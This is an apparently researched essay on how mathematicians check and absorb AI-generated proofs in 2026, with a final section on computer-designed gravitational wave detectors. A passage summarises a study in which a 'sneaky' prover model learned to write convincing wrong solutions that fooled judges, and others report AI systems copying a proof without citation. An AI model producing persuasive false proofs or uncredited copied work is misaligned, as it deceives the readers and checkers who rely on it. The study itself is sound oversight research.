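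OpenAI released a prose paper along with a Lean proof, so mathematicians had a text to learn from on the first day, which they did not have for the Riemann hypothesis. They could also explain what the theorem says and why to trust it. Explaining the mechanism is harder, because it requires saying what drives the flow to concentrate, why viscosity fails to stop it, and whether the same thing could happen in other equations. When the proof appeared, mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

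The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for solving this problem. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, which gives people time to absorb a solution as well as check it for mistakes. TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the institute had not accepted the solution the day after the announcement, and that two mathematicians were in a dispute with OpenAI over credit. The institute's rules would not have allowed it to accept the solution that soon, even if the proof was sound.

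### Who checked the October results

OpenAI had released ten results in August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

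The October release was less thoroughly checked. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, which left readers to check the other 419. Within two days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier mathematics, which seems fair, but the count includes only the mistakes people found in the first few days.

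People also had to check that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. Buzzard says this is the first thing to ask of any Lean proof, but according to Leech and colleagues, no one had confirmed it four days after the release. The check was easy for the result on the zeta function, whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Many other problems involve objects much harder to define.

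Some papers in the release depend on others. One addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 does with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. The corresponding question for fractions stayed open because no one could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The new 62-page proof avoids this obstacle, but it relies on two other results from the release. Both were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a reader who checked the whole proof would still not know whether the theorem was true.

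AI developers can misjudge their own proofs. In February OpenAI published attempts at ten problems from First Proof, an independent test of AI on new mathematics. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company at first thought its solution to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

### Errors in long human proofs

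People miss errors in one another's proofs too. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors. When Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, one large case still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Axiom Math formalised the classification in October 2026, using dozens of AI agents over 24 days, and found further errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

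Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades before anyone checked every step. Most of the errors were minor, which suggests that experts can understand an argument well enough to get the substance right even when the printed text is wrong. If a step fails, someone who knows its purpose can often find another way to achieve it. An unformalised machine proof may contain no more errors than a human one, but at first there may be no one who understands the argument well enough to repair it.

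### An expert reads a machine proof

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the October release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working towards a proof of one of the theorems, the Unique Games Conjecture.

A unique game is a puzzle in which the player gives each point a colour. Each rule links two points, and the colour of either one determines the colour the other must have. If some colouring obeys every rule, the player can find it easily by trying each colour for a starting point and following the rules from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard once a few rules have to be broken. He proposed that if P ≠ NP, as most experts assume, and there are enough colours, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which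 some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

The conjecture matters because, if true, it would limit how well efficient algorithms can solve many practical-looking problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

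OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work. She wanted to know what one central component guaranteed, both when a good colouring exists and when none does. The paper scattered the answer over many pages, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra to put it together. The proof also encodes colourings through a strange new recursive construction, and she suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

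This was a first night's reading, so it provides little evidence of how long the paper will remain hard to understand. It does show that a specialist can know a theorem is true, know the history of the problem as well as anyone, and still be unable to follow the proof without help.

Roman Sauer had a better experience with two other papers. He often replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Proofs and Prompts quotes him as being astonished to find this technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. When a machine proof builds on methods people already know, they have some of the understanding it requires before they read it.

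### Tao's five stages

In August, before either of OpenAI's autumn announcements, Terence Tao described what might happen if proofs became easy to produce. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) begins with a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and asks what mathematics would still lack if it met that goal. Each answer adds a stage, for a total of five.

**Proof generation** turns an open problem into a proposed solution. This used to be the slow stage, and mathematicians organised journals, prizes and careers around the scarcity of proofs. If AI makes it fast, unfinished work piles up at the later stages, and good problems may run short. Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that open problems are a resource the community developed over decades or even centuries, and that they give the community structure and a way to measure progress.

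**Verification** is necessary because a goal of producing solutions would also reward wrong ones. Tao cites a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős that already had dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of these, no expert had volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters said they were not qualified to check it themselves. The 419 unformalised manuscripts added to this backlog of unconfirmed proofs in a single day.

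**Exposition** means writing the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it. Faster verification adds to the backlog of verified proofs that still lack a readable account. OpenAI supplied a paper for every result, but Wilton's first impression was that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". Someone still needs to rewrite papers like the one Moshkovitz read.

Acceptance requires other mathematicians to digest a result and use it in their own work. Journals organise part of this through editors and referees, who are mostly volunteers and get little credit. Well-written AI papers could overwhelm them as easily as bad ones. Tao argues that authors and their tools can encourage acceptance through good writing but can't bring it about alone. Wilton objected that OpenAI had not submitted its papers to journals, which he thought would make it impossible for the community to digest them. That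 goes too far, since mathematicians often learn from work outside journals, as they did with the Riemann proof. But journal editors ask particular people to read a particular paper, and without such a request an obscure result may never be read.

**Absorption into standard theory** is the slowest stage. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results, replace its first proof with a better one, and teach it to students. The backlog at this stage consists of published papers that no one has worked into textbooks. If Moshkovitz's more natural proof exists, finding it would be part of this work. Tao considers this the most valuable stage, partly because many applications only become possible after it. AI systems benefit too, because their training data includes the theories people have refined in this way.

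Mathematicians rarely had to list these stages, because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem had generally developed a technique, could explain it, and later taught it to students. The number of problems solved was therefore a reasonable measure of progress. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. An AI system can increase the number of solved problems without producing anyone who can teach the technique. In an open letter quoted in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026), mathematicians similarly call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

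### How fast a backlog grows

Automating one stage may not help the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 correct new results reach a field each month, and that its specialists can check 20 and digest 5, where "digest" covers Tao's last three stages. After a year, they have checked 240 of the 360 results and digested 60, which leaves 120 unchecked and 180 verified but not understood.

If software checked every result as it arrived and nothing else changed, the total backlog would still be 300 results, all verified but not understood. Even if no new results came in, the field would need another five years to understand them.

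Automating checks helps more if it frees people to do other work. If checking a result takes a specialist one week and digesting it takes four, automating the checks on 20 results a month would free 20 weeks of specialists' work, enough to digest five more results.

| Situation after one year (invented numbers) | Waiting for a check | Verified, not digested | Digested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check 20 and digest 5 a month | 120 | 180 | 60 |
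| Software checks all 30, people digest 5 | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Software checks all 30, people digest 10 | 0 | 240 | 120 |

In the last case, the backlog still grows, but by 20 results a month instead of 25. It will keep growing as long as results arrive faster than people digest them, whatever happens at the stages in between.

The model is too pessimistic in some ways. It assumes that every result is equally worth digesting, although mathematicians could safely ignore many of them. It also assumes that people digest results one at a time, although a single new idea might explain dozens. And a verified theorem can be useful before anyone understands it. For example, four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the result on the zeta function. Aaronson points out, though, that the larger benefits would come from the ideas in the proofs. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372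 results could use those ideas to do many new things.

### Why fluent proofs can teach badly

AI could presumably reduce the backlog by writing better papers. Tao expects AI's exposition to improve considerably but warns that a proof can be too polished to learn from.

Human authors leave signs of where they struggled. They may apologise for an awkward step, prove a lemma with unusual care, or change notation halfway through. Tao calls these signs "natural friction". They show readers where to slow down and pass on knowledge that experts seldom state outright. He contrasts them with artificial friction, such as typos and poor organisation, which only makes a paper harder to read. Heavy polishing can remove both kinds. Routine and difficult steps then look equally easy, and a reader can follow every line without noticing which one contains the new idea.

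Tao's example is his own struggle with the papers of Jean Bourgain, a famously terse mathematician. As a young man, he covered one of them in frustrated notes. Working through the papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. But one person's memory is weak evidence for a general claim about learning. Tao was an exceptional student, and many other readers of such papers probably gave up.

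Tao says that current AI writing often dwells on trivial points and hurries past, or even obscures, the most novel part of an argument. Its grammar and formatting are nearly flawless, so readers can't easily spot these problems at first glance. AI-written papers also tend to omit the overview that would help readers decide whether to continue, and they tend not to relate the result to earlier work.

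Readers would also benefit from knowing what the author tried before the final argument worked, which they can ask a human author. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The company called them "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues object to the term because the summaries are compressed accounts of the attempts. An AI tutor can partly make up for this by answering questions about a proof, as Astra did for Moshkovitz. But a reader has to know enough to ask the right question, and Moshkovitz had years of experience with the problem.

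### First Proof's second batch

Most evidence about AI and mathematics comes from companies that choose which successes to announce. First Proof's second batch, whose results appeared on 10 June 2026, was a more controlled test. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes how ten researchers from different fields each contributed a problem they had solved but not published, so that no system could have seen the answer in training. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving them no human help, and 30 mathematicians judged the answers.

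The referees assessed exposition as well as correctness. According to Tao, a solution passed only if the referees considered it essentially flawless or thought it needed just minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six problems. It used ChatGPT to write answers and an "advisory council" of chatbots from three companies to check or improve them. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles came second, followed by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and a system from Princeton. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that on some of the unsolved problems the systems seemed to need one more unexpected idea, and that on others they had the right approach but could not work out all the details.

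Castelvecchi also quotes Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, who was surprised by an "egregious" lack of citations. Several systems solved one problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result. In places they copied its phrases line by line and reused its notation, but didn't cite it. The missing citation also makes the proof harder to learn from, because readers don't know where the idea came from or where to find a fuller explanation.

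Newer models would probably solve more of these problems. Moshkovitz complained in October about irrelevant and confusing citations, which suggests that the writing has improved less. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases and said it would fund workshops and conferences on major AI results.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

OpenAI had studied a simpler version of this problem two years earlier. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers.

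The method trains a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as likely correct, but these must actually be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions from both roles and repeat the process. As the verifier gets better at detecting wrong solutions, the helpful prover has to make its reasoning easier to check.

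As training went on, human judges with limited time also became more accurate at assessing the helpful solutions. But they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, so the training taught the model to write more convincing wrong answers too.

Training a model only to get the right answer produced the highest accuracy but made its solutions harder to follow, and the judges made nearly twice as many mistakes when they assessed them. Training for legibility produced a smaller gain in accuracy.

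Proof assistants have since weakened one reason to accept that tradeoff. A developer who only wants to know whether a proof is correct can have the model write it in Lean. Anyone who wants people to understand the proof still needs readable text, and the 2024 method would only partly meet that need. Its judges had to decide whether a solution was right, but no one tested whether they could explain it afterwards or use its method on another problem.

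## The Jacobian and unit distance counterexamples

Earlier in 2026, AI systems had disproved two famous conjectures, and mathematicians found these results much easier to absorb. OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, and Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, four months before he announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People could check both results and largely explain them within days or weeks.

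### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). Another polynomial map, *G*(*u*, *v*) = (*u* − *v*², *v*), undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. With two variables, it is the rate at which the first output changes with *x* times the rate at which the second changes with *y*, minus the same product with *x* and *y* exchanged. For *F* this gives 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1. At any point where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally invertible, which means inputs close enough to that point all have different outputs. By contrast, the map (*x*², *y*) has determinant 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = 0, and it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0)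 to (1, 0).

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that it does, for any number of real or complex variables. The conjecture would be false if it included maps that aren't polynomial. For example, the map (*e*^*x*, *ye*^(−*x*)) has Jacobian determinant 1 everywhere, but it has no inverse because adding 2π*i* to *x* leaves its output unchanged.

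### A formula anyone can check

Alpöge found his counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and posted it on X on 19 July. It is a map with three variables and these three outputs:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

To check the map, one first calculates the determinant from the nine rates of change. Everything cancels except −2, so the map meets Keller's condition. One then substitutes the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which all give (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for instance, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Because the map sends three inputs to the same output, it has no inverse.

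Software confirmed the counterexample almost at once. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it separately in Isabelle, another proof assistant. These checks meant that nobody had to rely on an AI's word, which could have misled them. According to the blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), Claude was asked about the conjecture two days later and replied that no one had found a counterexample.

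Checking the arithmetic does not show how anyone could have found the formula. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the formula is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed. He thought the main lesson was that there are "a lot of polynomials", more than people could easily go through unaided, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

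A blind search is unlikely to have found this counterexample. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three outputs have 360 to adjust. The map's Jacobian determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, made a similar count and concluded that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

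### Tao's digestion

Terence Tao published his explanation on his blog, What's new, two days after Alpöge's post. It begins with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. If you see only the product, (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), the linear factor could have been any of the three, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if you knew that the linear factor's root was close to 1, you could recover the pair. A small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly, so you can still tell which root is which, provided the linear factor does not share a root with the quadratic. Multiplication is therefore locally but not globally invertible, as a counterexample requires.

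The rest of the work is to turn this into a map with three inputs and three outputs. Write the linear polynomial as *as* + *bt* and the quadratic as *cs*² + *dst* + *et*². That makes five input coefficients, and their product has four. Tao imposes two conditions:

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1 and *ad* + *bc* = 1.

The left side of the first equation is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root, so setting it to 1 ensures that they don't. This also rules out doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic, which would leave the product unchanged. The second equation fixes one coefficient of the cubic. Three dimensions remain on each side.

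The pairs that satisfy both equations form a curved region in five-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about three-dimensional space. Tao shows that the region is equivalent to three-dimensional space. When *a* is not zero, *b* and *c* can take any value, and the equations then determine *d* and *e*. When *a* is zero, the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, which force *b* = *c* = 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. Each value of *a* therefore gives a plane. Tao then finds coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* that fit the planes together, with *a* = *x* and *b* = 1 + *xy*. In these coordinates, multiplication is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of scale and order.

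The three points that looked arbitrary correspond to the three ways of splitting the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which factors as *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2). The linear polynomial *xs* + (1 + *xy*)*t* is *t* at the first point, *s* − *t*/2 at the second and −(*s* + *t*/2) at the third.

Tao admitted that one step still seemed like a miracle to him. He had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the region turns into ordinary space only for certain choices of the second condition. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (August 2026) gives a general criterion that explains this without coordinates.

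The August paper credits the first geometric explanation to a comment Andy Jiang posted the day after the counterexample. That explanation was also found using AI. Tao later set out to retell such an explanation with little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible. He disclosed using a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses tangent lines to explain another picture, which David Speyer gave on 23 July. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for the curve behind Alpöge's map there are usually three. Choosing a tangent and a distance along it determines a point. This map from choices to points is three-to-one, but it is not locally invertible along the curve itself, where two tangents merge. A change of variables moves this failure to infinity,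 which Keller's condition does not rule out.

### Whether the human is only a messenger

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay against using AI in mathematics, Weinreich (2026) takes Tao's post as a warning. Weinreich compares it to a chess novice playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves to the other board. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich argues that if AI both writes and digests mathematics, people will be left in the same position, and that writing up an argument oneself is an irreplaceable part of coming to understand it.

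Weinreich describes Tao's post as a report of AI-generated thoughts, which goes further than Tao's disclosure. But even if a chatbot had supplied every idea, that would not settle whether Tao understood them. The novice's trick stops working when one of the grandmasters leaves, and the corresponding test for a mathematician is what they can do without the AI. Buzzard suggested a similar standard to Roytburg, that understanding a result means being able to regenerate it yourself from the idea.

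Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, came close to meeting that standard. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he set out to show how someone could have found the map without AI. An output of an invertible polynomial map cannot be a product of two smaller polynomials, so any map that meets Keller's condition and has an output that factors is a counterexample. A former student pointed out that Alpöge's third output factors. This reminded van den Essen of *x* + *x*²*y*, the simplest polynomial in two variables that factors and could still pass a basic test for belonging to such a map. He extended it to *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, assumed that the other two outputs were linear in *z*, and made the simplest choice at every later step. Solving the resulting equations gave Alpöge's map, up to a rescaling of the variables.

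Hindsight helped him a great deal. He first assumed that *x* + *x*²*y* itself was too much to hope for as an output of such a map in three variables, though his result later showed that it can be one. He thought of trying *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* instead while looking at Alpöge's example, and he might never have done so without the AI's answer. But he can now explain the result without the AI, giving a reason for each step of his derivation that a reader can question.

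People can therefore understand a result that a machine found, and I see no reason why a machine's explanation should be different from a textbook's. In either case, the reader has to work to understand it. Tao did some of that work by restating the geometry in terms of analysis, which he knows best, and by identifying the step he could not yet explain. He also wrote the post as an exercise for himself, which is the kind of writing Weinreich values.

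The objection is stronger for people with less experience. Tao and van den Essen learned to judge arguments long before they could ask a chatbot about them, so their success is weak evidence about students who learn mostly from AI explanations. Published papers also don't show how well a person understands the work. Weinreich says that tens of sequels appeared within a week of the counterexample, many of them written with heavy AI assistance. Gao's paper, which extends the construction to every dimension above two, discloses that the main idea was Gao's and that Claude helped with the proofs and the writing, but a reader cannot tell from the text how much of it Gao could reproduce alone.

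### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid can give more. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², almost every point in a large grid with spacing 1 has 16 others at distance √65, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns that distance into one unit.

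The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of partners, but it also lengthens the distance, which requires a larger grid. As a result, the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, meaning that for any fixed *ε* above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+*ε*) once *n* was large enough.

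OpenAI's model proved this false. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model's construction generalises the grid. The grid point (*a*, *b*) can be treated as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Among these numbers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and choosing between such factors produces the different directions. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and moved to ever larger number systems, made by adding the roots of more complicated equations. In a suitable system, a single prime splits into many factors and so offers many choices.

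If the system has size *f*, its whole numbers form a regular lattice in 2*f* dimensions, which one then projects onto the plane. The number of steps of length one grows like *u*^*f* for some constant *u*, and the number of points like *C*^*f* for a larger constant *C*. Ignoring losses at the edge of the pattern, each of the *n* points has about *n*^*ε* partners, where *ε* = log *u* / log *C*, which does not shrink as *f* grows. Larger number systems usually become irregular in ways that would cancel this gain, but the towers of number systems that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich studied in the 1960s keep these irregularities under control.

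People had to check the proof of the unit distance counterexample, because they could not verify the result by substituting numbers, as they could with the Jacobian map. Alon and colleagues work out an explicit example in which *ε* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for *n*^*ε* to reach 2.

### What the nine mathematicians added

The model produced its proof in a single attempt, and people then improved the exposition with OpenAI's Codex. Daniel Litt, one of nine outside mathematicians who wrote about the result, knew the Golod–Shafarevich towers and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. The group then rewrote the proof in only a few pages. The original used a carefully balanced number of primes, but Will Sawin saw that one prime, used many times, was enough. The group also traced the proof's main ideas to earlier work on number fields that the AI's paper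 had not properly cited.

The group could also explain why people had missed the construction. Most experts believed Erdős and were trying to prove the conjecture. Sawin adds that the obvious generalisation, which uses a larger but fixed number system, gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system one picks. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of growing systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found the idea hard to control.

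Sawin then made the exponent explicit in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and he found serious obstacles to using the construction for two related problems. Knowing where a method is likely to fail is good evidence of understanding it. But the nine did not all understand the proof equally well. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail.

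### Why these results were easy to absorb

The Jacobian map fits on three lines, and the unit distance proof takes only a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought that checking the proof went smoothly because it was short. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer.

Both also rely on mathematics that specialists already knew. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine would have found the unit distance counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them to look for one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some support, reporting a later experiment in which a different AI system, with no internet access, arrived at the same central design. But a result that needs no new ideas may not teach much. Thomas Bloom thought the disproof had taught mathematicians something about how much number theory can contribute to geometry,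 but that it lacked the powerful new geometric tools a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

Later AI results often share the second feature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also rests on established number theory, but it first appeared as millions of lines of Lean code. Counterexamples were a minority in OpenAI's October release. A counterexample can also be hard to check if no one can write it down and test it directly, as with unit distances. Few later results combine familiar methods with an argument short enough for a specialist to read in an afternoon.

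## Gravitational wave detectors designed by computer search

Computers also give physicists answers that are easier to check than to explain. Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, has used search programs since 2014 to design experiments with light. His largest project produced layouts for gravitational wave detectors that outperform the best human designs in simulation. Physicists took months to work out how one of these layouts does so.

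### What the detectors measure

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time, such as those from two colliding black holes. They stretch distances in one direction while shrinking them in another. The LIGO observatory's two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, use lasers to look for this effect. In each, a beam splitter (a partly reflecting mirror) divides the light between two four-kilometre arms at right angles. Mirrors send the light back, and the two beams recombine. If one arm becomes longer than the other, the beams return slightly out of step, which changes the light at the output. The change in length is less than the width of a proton, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

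Quantum noise in the laser light limits a detector's sensitivity. Photons arrive at random, which adds noise to the reading. A stronger laser reduces this noise, but its photons also push harder and more unevenly on the mirrors. Much of detector design involves arranging the optics so that these two kinds of noise partly cancel at the frequencies that matter. LIGO's designers added mirrors that trap light in the arms and recycle light that would otherwise escape. They also use "squeezed" light, which fluctuates less in one respect and more in another.

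### Turning layouts into numbers

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) estimated how many layouts people had left unexplored. One laser, two detectors and three mirrors or beam splitters allow 3,420 layouts. Five optical elements allow about 2.6 million, and eight allow more than a billion. Each layout also has its own distances, reflectivities and laser powers to adjust.

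No one can try so many layouts one by one, so the physicists built a single adjustable layout that contains a vast number of others. It is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter (or a one-way device for light) surrounded by four mirrors. Lasers and sources of squeezed light feed three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth. A program can effectively remove a mirror by gradually making it fully transparent. It can therefore choose a layout by adjusting numbers, up to 187 for a 3 × 3 grid and 463 for a 5 × 5 grid. One group of settings reproduces Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors.

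A simulator then calculates the ratio of noise to signal at 100 frequencies. The program tries to lower the logarithm of this ratio across the whole range, with a penalty for laser power that would damage the optics or overload the detector. The score doesn't include any principles of how a detector ought to work. When the simulator used fewer than 100 frequencies, the program exploited the gaps by placing very narrow resonances exactly at the sampled frequencies.

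The search program, Urania, keeps a pool of thousands of designs, most of which start from random settings. It runs about 1,000 searches at a time. Each search picks a design, favouring the better ones, nudges its settings at random, and improves them step by step until no small change helps. Successful designs replace their predecessors, while a separate process deletes parts that make no difference. In total, the searches took about 1.5 million processor hours. Most of the time the designs barely improved, but occasionally one improved suddenly when the program found a new strategy.

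Like Appel and Haken's program for the four-colour theorem, Urania follows a procedure that people wrote and understand. It does not require a neural network, and its simulator uses established physics. The finished designs are hard to understand because no one chose each part for a particular purpose.

### How much better the designs are

To make the comparison fair, the physicists first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target. A design therefore needed a different layout as well as better settings to beat the tuned version. They collected 59 such designs in a public "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo", though parts of the paper give the number as 50.

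| Target | Frequencies | Designs | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hole mergers and general use | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same event twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for neutron star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which would mean nearly 70 times as many detections. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Rana Adhikari's group, now says about 50 times.

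Adhikari also told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found. That is much smaller than the gains in the table, but LIGO is an existing detector. The table's gains are for simulated detectors, each at the frequency where it does best.

### What the physicists could explain

Adhikari said the first outputs looked alien, with "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". The physicists began by simplifying them. They set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective and kept the change if performance barely dropped. They also replaced some groups of mirrors with a single equivalent mirror, and sections that carried almost no signal with plain lasers. Then they looked for arrangements they recognised. At this point, the paper cites Ted Chiang's story about humans deciphering metahuman science.

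Most of the designs the physicists studied share an unusual core. Each arm has its own laser, instead of sharing one as in LIGO, and a beam splitter combines the light leaving the arms. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light has opposite signs at the beam splitter's two outputs, but the gravitational wave signal has the same sign at both. Closing one output with a mirror therefore cancels the laser light and strengthens the signal. The physicists later connected this core to a proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders.

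They explained three designs in detail:

- **The general-purpose design** sends the signal through an extra three-kilometre cavity before detecting it. Changes in the laser's brightness push the mirrors, and the moving mirrors alter the timing of the light waves. Because these two disturbances are linked, reading the right mixture of them cancels much of the noise, and the cavity adjusts the mixture for each frequency. According to Quanta Magazine, the team took months to see this. The principle goes back to Russian physicists who had worked it out decades earlier, but no one had tried it in an experiment.
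- **The supernova design** contains a 17-metre cavity with mirrors that weigh only ten grams. Light pushes these mirrors, their movement changes the light, and the light returns to the main detector. The loop behaves like a spring, and it amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew about such "optical springs" in LIGO's layout, and this design generalises them.
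- **The neutron star design** uses similar light mirrors but feeds in one of its lasers from an unexpected place. The paper calls it the least intuitive of the three.

The physicists tested the second explanation by making every mirror in the simulator infinitely heavy, so that light could no longer move it. The amplification disappeared, as it should if the spring caused it. Such a test is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of the diagram.

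For the neutron star design, the researchers gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler detector. Their explanation therefore covers a less sensitive detector than the one Urania found, and it is less clear where the remaining factor of two comes from.

Most of the other designs have no published explanation of this kind, although many probably share the same core. Hanks described many of their tricks as still baffling in The Debrief. The German magazine Spektrum ran a headline about experiments that no human understands any more, which is wrong about the three designs above. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari published the whole collection partly because they hoped other physicists would find new ideas in it.

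### Simulated designs and working experiments

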